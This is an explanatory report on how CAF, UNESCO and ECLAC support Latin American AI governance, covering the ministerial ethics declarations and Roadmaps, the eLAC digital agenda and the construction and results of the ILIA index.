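# CAF and ECLAC in Latin American AI governance: the ministerial summits, the ILIA index and the officials who led them

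## The two institutions and the officials behind their AI work

CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, and ECLAC, the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, help governments in the region coordinate their policies on artificial intelligence (AI). CAF is a lender, while ECLAC, often referred to by its Spanish initials, CEPAL, is a research and convening body. Since 2023, CAF and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, have backed three ministerial summits on the ethics of AI, in Santiago (2023), Montevideo (2024) and Santo Domingo (2026). Over the same years, ECLAC has worked with Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) on the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which scores countries each year on how ready they are for AI, how much they use it and how they govern it.

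UNESCO and CAF back the ministerial summits, while CENIA and ECLAC produce the ILIA index. The two programmes are easy to confuse because some of the same ministers and funders take part in both. CAF supported the first edition of the index but does not write it, and ECLAC does not run the summits.

### What CAF and ECLAC are

CAF began as the Corporación Andina de Fomento, a development corporation for the Andean countries, and kept the initials when it expanded beyond the Andes. In a speech published by CAF (2026), its executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, credits the idea to two presidents of the 1960s, Carlos Lleras Restrepo of Colombia and Eduardo Frei Montalva of Chile. The bank is owned by 24 countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and Europe and 13 private banks, according to DR1's *Julissa Cruz Abreu appointed CAF Director of Sustainable Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

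Countries hold different classes of shares in CAF. In December 2025, CAF (2025) announced that Barbados had become a "Series A" member and that Haiti and Saint Kitts and Nevis had begun to join through "Series C" shares. Once they complete the formalities, these shares will give them access to credit and technical cooperation (studies, advice and training that the bank pays for). The loans are far larger than the technical cooperation. In the same week, the bank approved a $3.175 billion package for five countries, for projects including the Quito metro, Mexican power lines and water supply in Santo Domingo. A summit on AI ethics or an adviser to a ministry costs very little compared with a metro line, so CAF can be a prominent backer of AI policy without AI being a large part of its work.

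The UN set up ECLAC in 1948, with headquarters in Santiago. Its member states include every country in the region and several outside it, and the UN Secretary-General appoints its head. ECLAC does not make loans. Its staff publish economic research, advise governments on request, and organise meetings where governments negotiate. ECLAC is also the technical secretariat of eLAC, the region's digital agenda, so it prepares and supports the ministerial conferences where governments agree on that agenda.

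Neither CAF nor ECLAC can make rules for a state. CAF can put terms on a loan or pay for the study on which a ministry bases an AI strategy, and ECLAC can publish a ranking that embarrasses a government, but a national parliament or ministry has to act before the law changes. The heads of the two institutions answer to different people. CAF's board, which represents the shareholders, elects the executive president, so the governments that borrow from the bank also help choose who runs it. ECLAC's executive secretary is a UN official.

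| Programme | Funds or supports | Convenes | Hosts | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics summits | UNESCO and CAF | The host government, with UNESCO and CAF | Chile (2023), Uruguay (2024), Dominican Republic (2026) | Governments, which negotiate each declaration |
| ILIA index | 2023: Inter-American Development Bank, CAF and Organization of American States; 2025: European Union | CENIA and ECLAC | ECLAC, at its Santiago headquarters | CENIA in 2023; CENIA with ECLAC staff by 2025 |
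| eLAC digital agenda | ECLAC, with European Union support | ECLAC | Chile (2024 conference) | Governments, with ECLAC as technical secretariat |

ECLAC's part in the index has grown. It provided the venue and the opening speaker for the launch in August 2023, where its executive secretary welcomed an index that CENIA had developed. ECLAC's *Artificial Intelligence Can Contribute to Transforming Development Models in Latin America* (2023) lists the three supporting bodies in the table, as well as technical help from UNESCO and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Two years later ECLAC and CENIA presented the third edition jointly, though ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025) still described CENIA as the body that prepared the index and ECLAC as its collaborator.

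The companion volume of country profiles and methods, *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), lists seven coordinators, four from CENIA and three from ECLAC. The European Union paid for the volume through Global Gateway, its programme of investment abroad. The UN published it with the usual notice that the views are the authors' own and may differ from those of the UN or its member countries. The recent editions can therefore fairly be called a joint product of CENIA and ECLAC, although ECLAC should not be credited with the first.

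### The UNESCO Recommendation and its two tools

The summits are based on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the organization's member states adopted at its General Conference in November 2021. The Recommendation sets out values and principles, including human rights, fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and care for the environment, and applies them to policy areas such as data, education, health and work. States undertake to consider it and to report on what they have done, but it is not a treaty, and no court or regulator enforces it.

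UNESCO built two tools to help governments put the text into practice. In one, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a national team works through a long questionnaire on law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, which leads to a country report with recommendations. The main difference from ILIA is that the assessment doesn't rank countries. A government uses it to find its own gaps, whereas ILIA lets outsiders compare the country with its neighbours.

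The Ethical Impact Assessment examines one AI system. UNESCO designed it mainly for public bodies that are about to buy or deploy one. Officials describe what the system is for, explain whether an algorithm is a sensible way to do it, and identify the people it will affect. They then go through the Recommendation's principles one by one, asking what could go wrong and who would put it right. A health ministry might use it on a program that sorts patients by urgency. This second tool exists because a country can do well on the readiness assessment and still buy a bad system.

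### The people at CAF

Díaz-Granados, a Colombian, has led the bank since 2021. The board re-elected him in December 2025 for the 2026–2031 term. At the Santiago summit in October 2023, he promised that CAF would support the region's governments as they tried to act together on AI.

Christian Asinelli is CAF's corporate vice-president for strategic programming. His name appears beside Díaz-Granados's at the head of CAF and PNUD's *Los retos de la gobernanza digital en América Latina y el Caribe*, which records a meeting that CAF held with the UN Development Programme (PNUD in Spanish) in Montevideo in November 2025. Thirty-five people from nine countries, including legislators, heads of digital agencies, academics and campaigners, discussed how states should govern AI and other digital technology.

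CAF's technical team for that meeting came from its directorate for digital transformation and citizen services: Eduardo Chomali, a senior executive, and Martín Olmos and Alejandro Forero, principal executives. Three other CAF staff, Mauricio Agudelo, Enrique Zapata and Marcelo Facchina, appear in the acknowledgements of the index volume that Soto and colleagues coordinated. CAF staff therefore continued to support ILIA after the first edition, even though the European Union had become the funder.

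Julissa Cruz Abreu joined CAF in March 2026 as director of sustainable digital infrastructure. She had spent 25 years at Indotel, the Dominican telecoms regulator, most recently as executive director. There she presided over what DR1 calls the first auction of 5G spectrum in Central America and the Caribbean, and contributed to the national AI strategy. Her brief at CAF covers data centres, regional computing capacity and the energy that both need. This is closer to a development bank's ordinary business than ethics is, because a bank can lend against a data centre.

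### The people at ECLAC and CENIA

José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, a Costa Rican economist, was ECLAC's executive secretary when the index began and still held the post in mid-November 2026, when Xinhua's *Entrevista* (2026) quoted him on trade with Asia. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named him in 2022 to succeed Alicia Bárcena of Mexico, who had led the commission for almost 14 years. He had been Costa Rica's foreign trade minister and then the regional director of the International Labour Organization, according to La Nación's *Exministro costarricense Salazar-Xirinachs es nuevo secretario ejecutivo de Cepal*. He opened the launches of the index in 2023 and 2025.

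Sebastián Rovira and Valeria Jordán, officials in ECLAC's division of productive and business development, do the detailed work. With their colleague Laura Poveda, they coordinated the commission's share of the 2025 country profiles. As the division's name suggests, ECLAC thinks about AI as a question of what firms produce and how efficiently.

Álvaro Soto, a computer scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, became director of CENIA in 2021, according to RedCLARA's biography *Álvaro Soto*. He also directed the index. When ECLAC and CENIA launched its fourth edition on 20 October 2026, TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) gave his title as founding director. Ten days later, Zecchetto's *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia* (2026) introduced Pablo Barceló, until then one of the centre's principal researchers, as the new director. His plans include a new version of Latam-GPT,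 a language model for the region, and a network of regional centres that would share AI capacity.

Rodrigo Durán has been the other public face of the index. He was CENIA's director of outreach at the 2023 launch and its manager by September 2026. That month he told the Chilean newspaper La Tercera that AI carries no risk in itself and that the threat lies in people using it irresponsibly (Ferraro, 2026, *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*). Many AI safety researchers would disagree, since they also worry about systems that pursue aims nobody gave them.

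### The host governments and UNESCO

Aisén Etcheverry, then Chile's minister of science, technology, knowledge and innovation, links the two programmes more directly than anyone at CAF or ECLAC. In August 2023 she spoke at the first launch of the index. In October she led the Santiago summit, which her ministry had organised with UNESCO and CAF, and the negotiations between its delegations. Twenty countries signed the resulting declaration, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). In May 2024 she presented a new national AI policy with more than 100 actions promised for 2026, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con mas de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024).

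Chile has since changed its science minister twice. Aldo Valle held the post by October 2025, when ECLAC's *Third Edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index to Be Presented* (2025) listed him among the speakers, and Ximena Lincolao held it a year later. The index and the summits both continued after the minister who helped start them left office.

In Uruguay, AGESIC, the government's agency for digital services and the information society, took on the task. Hebert Paguas was its executive director when Montevideo hosted the second summit in 2024. Uruguay also succeeded Chile as chair of the Working Group, the intergovernmental body that continues the work between summits.

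The Dominican Republic then took over the chair for 2026–2027 at the close of the Santo Domingo summit, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Edgar Batista, who directs OGTIC, the Dominican government's information technology office, argued at the summit that AI needs rules. The government announced there that it would approve, by decree and within days, an ethics code covering how public bodies develop, buy and use AI, according to Fernández's *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (2026).

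Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, co-organised the Santiago meeting and linked it to the Recommendation. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics for Latin America from its Montevideo office, explained the organisation's aims after the 2026 summit.

### The reasons their leaders give

In Santiago, Díaz-Granados called AI a tool for economic and social development, for closing gaps in digital access, education and work, and for improving democratic government. He wanted the region to act as a bloc, and to move fast on the risks because its countries differ so much in digital maturity. Etcheverry also spoke of a bloc. The UN was about to publish a proposal on AI governance, and she thought it would be historic for Latin America to arrive with a common position, having had no part in such talks before. She also saw a chance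 for the region to help create the technology and decide its direction as well as use it, which it had missed doing with the internet.

It is less clear how high a priority AI is for CAF. In the January 2026 speech that CAF published, Díaz-Granados set out the bank's plans to 2031. He mentioned AI once, as a reason why the world needs the region's metals and minerals, and did not name it in any of his three pillars for the next five years. Two months earlier, participants in the bank's meeting with the UN Development Programme had feared that the region would export data and critical minerals and buy back finished models and software, a pattern they called "digital extractivism". Their report does not state CAF's official position, and the region can sell lithium and train engineers at the same time, but Díaz-Granados was presenting as a strength a trade that the bank's invited experts saw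 as a risk.

ECLAC's reason for working on AI has hardly changed since 2023. At the first launch, Salazar-Xirinachs said that governments should explicitly include AI in their "productive development policies", which are meant to help firms and sectors increase the amount and value of what they produce. He also warned about privacy and about bias in automated decisions. In 2025 he said that AI could help the region out of its "development traps" if governments linked their digital plans to those policies, according to ECLAC's *Latin America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition likewise calls for the region to take up AI to tackle the structural problems that limit its development.

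Salazar-Xirinachs makes much the same case for measures other than AI. In the Xinhua interview, he described most Latin American countries as caught in a trap of low capacity to grow, and offered closer trade with Asia as a way out. ECLAC had already identified this problem and presents AI as another way to address it, which helps explain why its index measures broadband and skills alongside governance.

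In 2025 Soto complained that countries showed great interest in AI but "no sense of urgency". The European Union, which pays for much of this work, also has a diplomatic reason for doing so. Ewout Sandker, who headed cooperation at its delegation in Chile, said in 2023 that AI had great potential for cooperation between the two regions, and pointed to the digital alliance they had agreed at a summit the month before.

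UNESCO's officials focus first on rights and inequality. Ramos said at Santiago that the aim was to reduce inequalities and bias and protect human rights, so that AI adapts to people's needs and not the other way round. In SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), Burbano said that the region is among the most unequal in the world, and that AI could widen or narrow its inequalities depending on how governments handle the technology.

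## What the ministerial declarations commit governments to

Ministers at the three ethics summits put many of these aims into declarations. None of the declarations is a treaty, and a government that ignores one faces no penalty. However, the ministers also created a Working Group, approved two Roadmaps of joint projects and promised to meet every year, which are the parts outsiders can check.

### Santiago, October 2023

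The first summit, on 23–24 October 2023, produced the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023). Most of its four pages are preamble and principle, with 14 opening paragraphs followed by 11 points that the ministers "proclaim". It ends with a short list of decisions.

The principles draw heavily on the UNESCO Recommendation. The ministers held that states are best placed to set rules for AI, and that companies and public bodies should look for harm in their systems and repair it. The wording is weaker on regulation and computing capacity: the signatories agreed to begin analysing whether they need new legal frameworks, and called it "advisable" to share computing capacity. A government could honour both points without changing a law or spending much money.

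The ministers approved a Working Group "with a view to" setting up an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. They chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country committed to naming a focal point, an official who would handle the work at home. The ministers agreed only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

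### Montevideo, October 2024

A year later, on 3–4 October 2024, the second summit adopted the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) and the first Roadmap. Twenty countries attended, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024), though the declaration refers only to "the countries gathered".

Three of the eight resolutions open with thanks, and two of those also contain decisions. In the one thanking Chile, the ministers passed the chair of the Working Group to Uruguay. In the one thanking UNESCO and CAF, they welcomed the two organisations' offer to keep supporting the group as its "technical secretary", with technical and financial help for the Roadmap. They set no end date for this support, dropping the two-year limit set in Santiago. The ministers also made the summit annual and told the Working Group, approved in Santiago a year earlier,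 to write its own terms of reference.

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) has five areas and eleven products.

| Area | Products |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A map of AI rules in the region; a method for drafting AI regulation and supervising compliance; a mechanism for coordinating against AI-driven disinformation |
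| Skills and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchanges and a guide on gender and AI; a study of racism and discrimination in public security |
| Environment and climate | A guide to using AI for disaster risk and conservation; a study of AI's own environmental risks |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on governing the data that train algorithms |

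The Roadmap gave governments 12 months to finish, although its title names two years. Only the recommendations on training data could take longer. The document is dated 2 October 2024, the day before the summit opened, so the focal points had evidently prepared the list before the ministers met.

All eleven products are studies, guides, methods, training or meetings. None obliges a government to pass a law, buy a supercomputer or stop using a system that discriminates. This is partly because countries weighed feasibility, timing and the availability of technical assistance when choosing them. The Roadmap is also meant to "guide and prioritize" UNESCO and CAF's support, and in places it reads like a work programme for the two organisations.

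In the declaration, the ministers also praised UNESCO's readiness assessment and a CAF guide to designing AI policy. This is not improper, and a small ministry may badly need the help, but the sponsors helped choose the tools and also paid for the work.

### Santo Domingo, June 2026

The countries at Montevideo unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host. In mid-September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates as 2–3 October. The summit took place almost nine months later, on 25–26 June 2026, and the organisers do not appear to have published a reason for the delay.

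Because of the delay, governments missed the first of their annual meetings, and the 12-month Roadmap ended without a summit to review its results. Uruguay kept the chair for about 20 months. The president's office still described the country as chair in a resolution authorising an official to travel to Santo Domingo, where it expected Uruguay to hand over the role (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2026).

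The official was Virginia Pardo, who directs the information society area at AGESIC, Uruguay's digital agency. The phrase "high-level authorities" in the summit's name covers officials like her, so a "ministerial" declaration doesn't imply that every country sent a minister. The resolution also named the declaration and Roadmap that the summit would adopt, another sign that officials do most of the negotiating beforehand.

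According to *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), governments approved a Roadmap for 2026–2027 with the same five areas and, again, a 12-month horizon. They made the Working Group a permanent coordinating body that will monitor the Roadmap, update its products and deal with other networks. They also made the summit an annual event, as they had already done in Montevideo. More than 20 countries took part, as SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, but neither source lists the countries.

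The OECD describes the new Roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) similarly credits the first two summits with laying the foundation and the third with agreeing "concrete priorities". The planned products include:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation
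- an open online course on gender and AI
- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on infrastructure and on "data sandboxes", where organisations can try out uses of data under supervision.

A standing group of specialists and a common standard would go further than anything on the first list. The course, studies and workshops are much like the earlier items.

### The proposed council

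The ministers in Santiago placed the intergovernmental council within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation and wanted it to strengthen the region's capacities, but they did not settle who would sit on it, what it could decide or who would pay for it.

The council does not appear in the Montevideo declaration or the first Roadmap. The ministers instead described the Working Group as a space for "permanent dialogue". They also added a paragraph on each country's power to set policy according to its own interests, priorities and circumstances, which would fit poorly with a strong regional council.

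The council is also missing from the OECD's account of Santo Domingo. A summary of a few paragraphs could easily omit a clause, so this is weak evidence that governments have dropped the idea. The change in the Working Group's status is better evidence. Governments approved the group at Santiago as a step towards a council, then made it permanent in its own right at Santo Domingo. The most likely reading is that the Working Group has taken the council's place, without any government having to vote the council down.

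Having a Working Group rather than a council may not matter much for the common position that Etcheverry wanted the region to take to the UN, because ministers can agree on one at a summit. It matters more between summits. The group's focal points can share drafts and follow up on late reports, but a council might have had its own budget and staff, and so depended less on UNESCO and CAF.

### Digital sovereignty

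In Santiago the ministers wrote of coordinated positions that would give the region "autonomy and independence" in decisions about AI. They also wanted the region's people to take part in research and development, not just supply raw data or do low-value hand labelling. These are recognisably concerns about sovereignty, though the ministers did not use the word.

The Montevideo ministers used the word "sovereignty" once, in the preamble, where they called the Roadmap an instrument to strengthen "the digital sovereignty of our region". They did not define the term, and it appears in neither the resolutions nor the Roadmap.

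Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic who did not attend the third summit, told SciDev.Net that the Santo Domingo agreement leaves out the word "sovereignty", which to him means using knowledge generated by and for the region. Around the time of the summit, academic and civil society groups called for "fair, sovereign and inclusive" AI governance in *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper for the UN's July dialogue on AI governance.

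Dropping the word may not mean much. It could reflect a political objection, or just a different drafter. In the second Roadmap, governments kept items similar to the products closest to Lecumberry's meaning, which are the studies of computing demand and the work on data. They were also willing to use the word again soon afterwards. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reports that an alliance launched in Madrid that November has digital sovereignty among its aims, although Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves.

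The term also covers two different aims. One is for the region to build its own models and computing centres, which requires governments to pool money and accept common rules. The other is for each state to set its own AI policy without outside interference, which requires neither. The Montevideo declaration includes both aims, a few paragraphs apart, and the ministers did not say which should take priority if they conflict.

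### Which risks the governments named

All three summits addressed bias and discrimination. In Santiago the ministers warned that AI could reinforce discrimination, exclusion and gender bias, and widen gaps between and within countries. The most pointed item is the first Roadmap's study of racism in public security, where a biased system can affect whom the police stop. The second Roadmap includes the gender course and keeps vulnerable groups as one of its five areas.

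Disinformation has risen fastest on the agenda. The Santiago ministers mentioned risks to democracy but not false content. A year later the Roadmap proposed a subgroup of national institutions to work on disinformation amplified by AI, especially around elections. By 2026 the subject had its own group of specialists and a playbook. Lecumberry welcomed the group. Luciana Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that nobody yet has a mathematical way to separate true from false output. If Benotti is right, the specialists will have to rely more on monitoring, evidence and public education than on a detector.

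The follow-up on jobs is limited. In Santiago, the ministers called it a priority to monitor AI's impact on workers and consider ways to protect them. The first Roadmap cites 2020 OECD figures that put more than 25% of the region's jobs at risk of automation, compared with an average of 14% across OECD members. Yet its two products in this area are a literacy framework and workshops for government leaders, neither of which would count lost jobs or help people who had lost them. Benotti says AI is already making it harder for technology graduates to find junior posts, and thinks regional coordination on this is very necessary.

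The Santiago Declaration contains little on the environment beyond a mention of sustainability among its principles. The first Roadmap includes two products on the subject, a guide to using AI for conservation and disaster response and a study of AI's water use, electricity use and emissions.

The first two declarations and the first Roadmap do not cover pre-release testing of the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, or incident reporting, which means telling a regulator when an AI system has caused harm. The OECD's account of the second Roadmap does not mention either. The closest substitutes are UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which the Santiago signatories agreed to take into account, and the new playbook, which covers only disinformation.

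Companies outside the region build the most advanced models, and Latin American ministries have little leverage over those companies. That may explain why testing is missing. It explains the lack of incident reporting less well, because harm occurs where people use a system, and countries that import the same products could learn much from each other's failures.

### ECLAC's separate channel

ECLAC's process is much older than the summits. Governments trace eLAC, the region's digital agenda, to a commitment they made in Rio de Janeiro in 2005, and they now renew the agenda about every two years. AI is one of its many subjects, along with internet access, cybersecurity, digital trade and online public services.

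The ninth conference met at ECLAC's headquarters in Santiago on 7–8 November 2024, five weeks after the Montevideo summit. CEPAL's *Informe de la Novena Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2025) lists 22 countries from the region, not including Argentina. They adopted a new agenda, eLAC2026. Panamá América's *Aprueban Agenda Digital latinoamericana para 'desarrollar y aprovechar' la IA* (2024) describes it as a two-year plan to develop and use digital technology and AI. ECLAC's *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects* (2024) reports that they also added "Digital Transformation" to the conference's title.

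The conference's own declaration, the *Santiago Declaration* (2024), deals with AI only in its preamble. There, governments stressed the need for ethical frameworks that respect human rights and privacy and can adapt as the technology changes. They wanted to balance protecting individuals with incentives for technological progress, and to encourage the use of AI in health, education, the environment and important industries. The seven resolutions adopt the agenda, continue the cooperation and thank participants.

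The emphasis on industry fits ECLAC's wider argument about the region's development traps, which the preamble repeats. It also fits the list of panelists, which included managers from Google, Amazon Web Services and Telefónica, along with Mauricio Agudelo of CAF.

The Montevideo ministers had asked for coordination with eLAC "where appropriate". In the eLAC declaration, governments acknowledged their "joint efforts" on AI governance but did not mention the summits, UNESCO or CAF. The two processes do share countries and people. Chile, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, the three chairs of the Working Group, are all officers of the eLAC conference. Pardo, whom Uruguay later sent to Santo Domingo, presented the progress report on the previous eLAC agenda. That agenda had its own working group on AI and a committee to measure results.

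This overlap can help, since the same official can carry a decision from one meeting to the next, but it can also mean that a small digital agency writes two reports on the same work. The Montevideo ministers wanted to avoid "duplication of efforts". Two months earlier, officials from 17 countries had met in Colombia for another text on AI, the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024).

Governments agreed to hold ECLAC's tenth conference in Brazil in 2026, but it does not appear to have met by early December. If it is delayed until 2027, eLAC2026's two-year period will have ended without a successor.

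Searching for these texts by name can be confusing because different texts share a name. "Santiago Declaration" can mean the text of the first ethics summit or that of the eLAC conference. "Montevideo Declaration" can mean a text of March 2023, from which the Santiago ministers took their passage about raw data and hand labelling, or one produced by a summit of parliamentarians in Uruguay in March 2026. The Internet Governance Forum (2026), a UN forum that helped to organise the parliamentarians' summit, annexed the later text to its summary.

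| Name | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Montevideo Declaration | 10 March 2023 | A text on AI and its impact in Latin America, earlier than the ethics summits |
| Santiago Declaration | 23–24 October 2023 | First ethics summit |
| Montevideo Declaration | 3–4 October 2024 | Second ethics summit |
| Santiago Declaration | 8 November 2024 | Ninth eLAC conference |
| Montevideo Declaration | 24 March 2026 | Summit of parliamentarians |

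### Who checks the promises

The declarations are good evidence of what governments will agree to in public, though not of what any government did next. About twenty countries with different politics accepted the same five areas in 2024 and again in 2026, and gave the Working Group a lasting role.

Under the first Roadmap, the Working Group reviews progress twice a year and reports to the summit. Countries' policies and projects go into UNESCO's online observatory of AI ethics, and one of the eleven products includes annual reports on how far the region has applied UNESCO's tools. No outside body audits the results. The Working Group consists of the governments themselves, and UNESCO and CAF serve as its technical secretariat and help pay for the products.

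The products are also the responsibility of the region as a whole, so no single country is at fault if a study is late. A country could sign every declaration without completing a readiness assessment or passing a law, and it would be hard to identify a clause it had broken.

After the Santo Domingo summit, Gisselle Burbano of UNESCO told SciDev.Net that the most important indicator is how many countries turn the commitments into public policies, rather than how many documents the process produces. Measuring this would require reviewing each country's laws, budgets and purchasing rules.

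## How the Latin American AI index is built and what it finds

Burbano suggests judging governments by the policies they adopt, which requires evidence from every country. ILIA is the closest thing the region has to a yearly collection of that evidence. The index scores each country out of 100, and governance accounts for a quarter of the score.

### Four editions and their backers

The first edition of the ILIA index, in 2023, covered 12 countries and mostly measured what a country needs before it can use AI, such as internet access and trained people. The second covered 19 countries and began to measure use. The 2025 edition covered the same 19 and based their scores on more than 100 sub-indicators. The fourth edition, presented on 20 October 2026, covers 20 countries. TeleSemana reports that it added Trinidad and Tobago and also compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal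 and Singapore.

In his foreword to the volume of profiles and methods, Salazar-Xirinachs dates ECLAC's joint work with CENIA to 2023, but it is clear only from 2025. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025. Executive Summary* (2025) names both bodies as leaders of that edition. According to Soto and colleagues, ECLAC also collected and analysed the edition's data on national AI strategies.

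In the 2025 volumes, the coordinators thank CAF staff, Google and Amazon Web Services, but do not indicate that the bank still pays for the index.

### From raw data to a score

CENIA and ECLAC take much of their data from other indices. Cybersecurity scores come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, and part of the ethics score comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures how countries protect rights and safety when they use AI. Companies supply other figures. Coursera, for instance, counted enrolments in 100 AI courses, and the team used Similarweb's data to estimate visits to 260 AI websites. The supercomputer data come mainly from a network of academic computing centres. Some of the company and supercomputer data are not public, so outsiders can't check them.

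The team first adjusts many figures for population, so that a small country can compete with Brazil. It then converts each one to a scale from 0 to 100. Soto and colleagues give the formula as:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

For measures where less is better, such as the price of broadband, the scale is reversed. The published cybersecurity scores don't quite follow this formula. Guatemala has the region's lowest value on legal measures, 6.99 out of 20, so it should score 0, but it scores 35. The team seems to have divided each value by the highest one instead. Either way, a country's score depends on the region's best result.

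Many countries are missing some data. The team filled the gaps in 24 sub-indicators using multiple imputation by chained equations, which involves estimating a missing figure from related figures several times and looking for a stable result. Analysts chose the final value partly by judging whether it was consistent with the rest of the data. The team published its settings, which makes the work easier to repeat. But some of the estimates look weak, because the team used only a country's total population to estimate missing figures for English proficiency and for science and engineering graduates.

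In other cases, the team filled gaps by copying the score of the country with the nearest income per person. Its table lists Venezuela's income as $15,943.60, dated 2023. That figure is almost certainly older, because the World Bank's series for Venezuela stops in 2014, before most of the country's economic collapse. It places Venezuela closest in income to Costa Rica and Chile, so any gap filled this way would overstate Venezuela's score, though the country still came last in 2025.

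Finally, the team averages the sub-indicators into indicators, then uses fixed weights to combine these into sub-dimensions, dimensions and a total score. The methods volume lists the weights but not the reasons for choosing them. Countries above 60 points are "pioneers", those from 35 to 60 are "adopters", and those below 35 are "explorers".

### Chile's 2025 score, step by step

| Dimension and weight | Sub-dimension and weight within it | Chile's score |
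|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors, 40% | Infrastructure, 45% | 63.81 |
| | Data, 25% | 65.77 |
| | Skills, 30% | 66.75 |
| Research, development and adoption, 35% | Research, 40% | 82.18 |
| | Innovation and development, 30% | 50.15 |
| | Adoption, 30% | 65.79 |
| Governance, 25% | Vision and institutions, 50% | 94.44 |
| | International links, 20% | 62.50 |
| | Regulation, 30% | 78.39 |

Soto and colleagues publish all five cybersecurity sub-indicators in the main 2025 report. Chile scored 73.5 for legal measures, 69.1 for technical measures, 68.7 for organisation, 59.2 for building skills and 84.0 for cooperation, an average of 70.89.

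Cybersecurity is 20% of the regulation score. The rest consists of AI laws (10%), where Chile scored 50, personal data protection (20%), where it scored 100, and ethics and sustainability (50%), where it scored 78.42:

(0.20 × 70.89) + (0.10 × 50) + (0.20 × 100) + (0.50 × 78.42) = 78.39

The three parts of governance then give:

(0.50 × 94.44) + (0.20 × 62.50) + (0.30 × 78.39) = 83.24

The same procedure gives 65.18 for enabling factors and 67.65 for research, development and adoption. The total is:

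(0.40 × 65.18) + (0.35 × 67.65) + (0.25 × 83.24) = 70.56

If the index weighted its three dimensions equally, Chile's total would rise to 72.0. Colombia would gain 2.2 points and Costa Rica 2.4, both more than Chile, because they score far better on governance than on the other two dimensions. Giving governance more weight helps countries like these, so it matters what the governance score includes.

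### What the governance score counts

Most of it counts documents, institutions and memberships. CENIA and ECLAC score a national AI strategy on how recent it is, who wrote it (a president's office scores higher than a ministry), whether it has been updated, whether it covers gender and sustainability, and whether it has an action plan and a budget. They also check whether a country belongs to international bodies and standards committees, and whether it has a data protection law and an authority to apply it.

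None of this measures how well the rules work. A country gets full marks for having a data protection authority, regardless of how many companies the authority inspects or fines. Costa Rica got no points for its data protection law, although the law is in force, because a bill to update it is under discussion. A few items cover more than whether rules and institutions exist. The team counts data centres with environmental certificates and gives most credit to standards that require outside audits, and the Global Index on Responsible AI covers government action as well as official frameworks.

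Passing an AI law has little effect on a country's total ILIA score. Going from no bill to a law adds at most 0.75 points. In 2025, only Peru and El Salvador scored 100 on this measure, because they had passed laws, while 11 countries with bills under discussion scored 50. Four of the six sub-indicators for ethics and sustainability concern energy or data centres, and together they are worth 2.5 points. Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of AI bills and laws is not enough to show their effects.

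A national AI strategy adds much more to a country's score. Costa Rica rose from ninth place in 2024 to fifth in 2025, gaining 12.75 points overall. About 10.7 of those points came from governance, largely because the country launched a strategy. Some of the gain may also reflect changes in the method, but a government that wants to move up the ranking quickly has a good reason to publish a strategy.

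A strategy's budget has a limited effect on its score because it is only one item on the indicator's list, and a country can make up the points elsewhere. Colombia's strategy has about $116 million assigned to it, while Chile's lists no total, only expected funding from the state and international partners. Chile scored 88.89 on the strategy indicator and Colombia 87.04.

### The 2026 results

Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* gives the totals of 35 and above, and TeleSemana lists the countries below 35.

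| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Pioneers | Chile 71.4, Brazil 68.4, Uruguay 67.0 |
| Adopters | Colombia 56.8, Costa Rica 56.0, Argentina 55.6, Peru 52.7, Mexico 52.0, Ecuador 51.8, Dominican Republic 45.1, Panama 39.3, El Salvador 37.9, Trinidad and Tobago 35.5 |
| Explorers | Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras, Venezuela |

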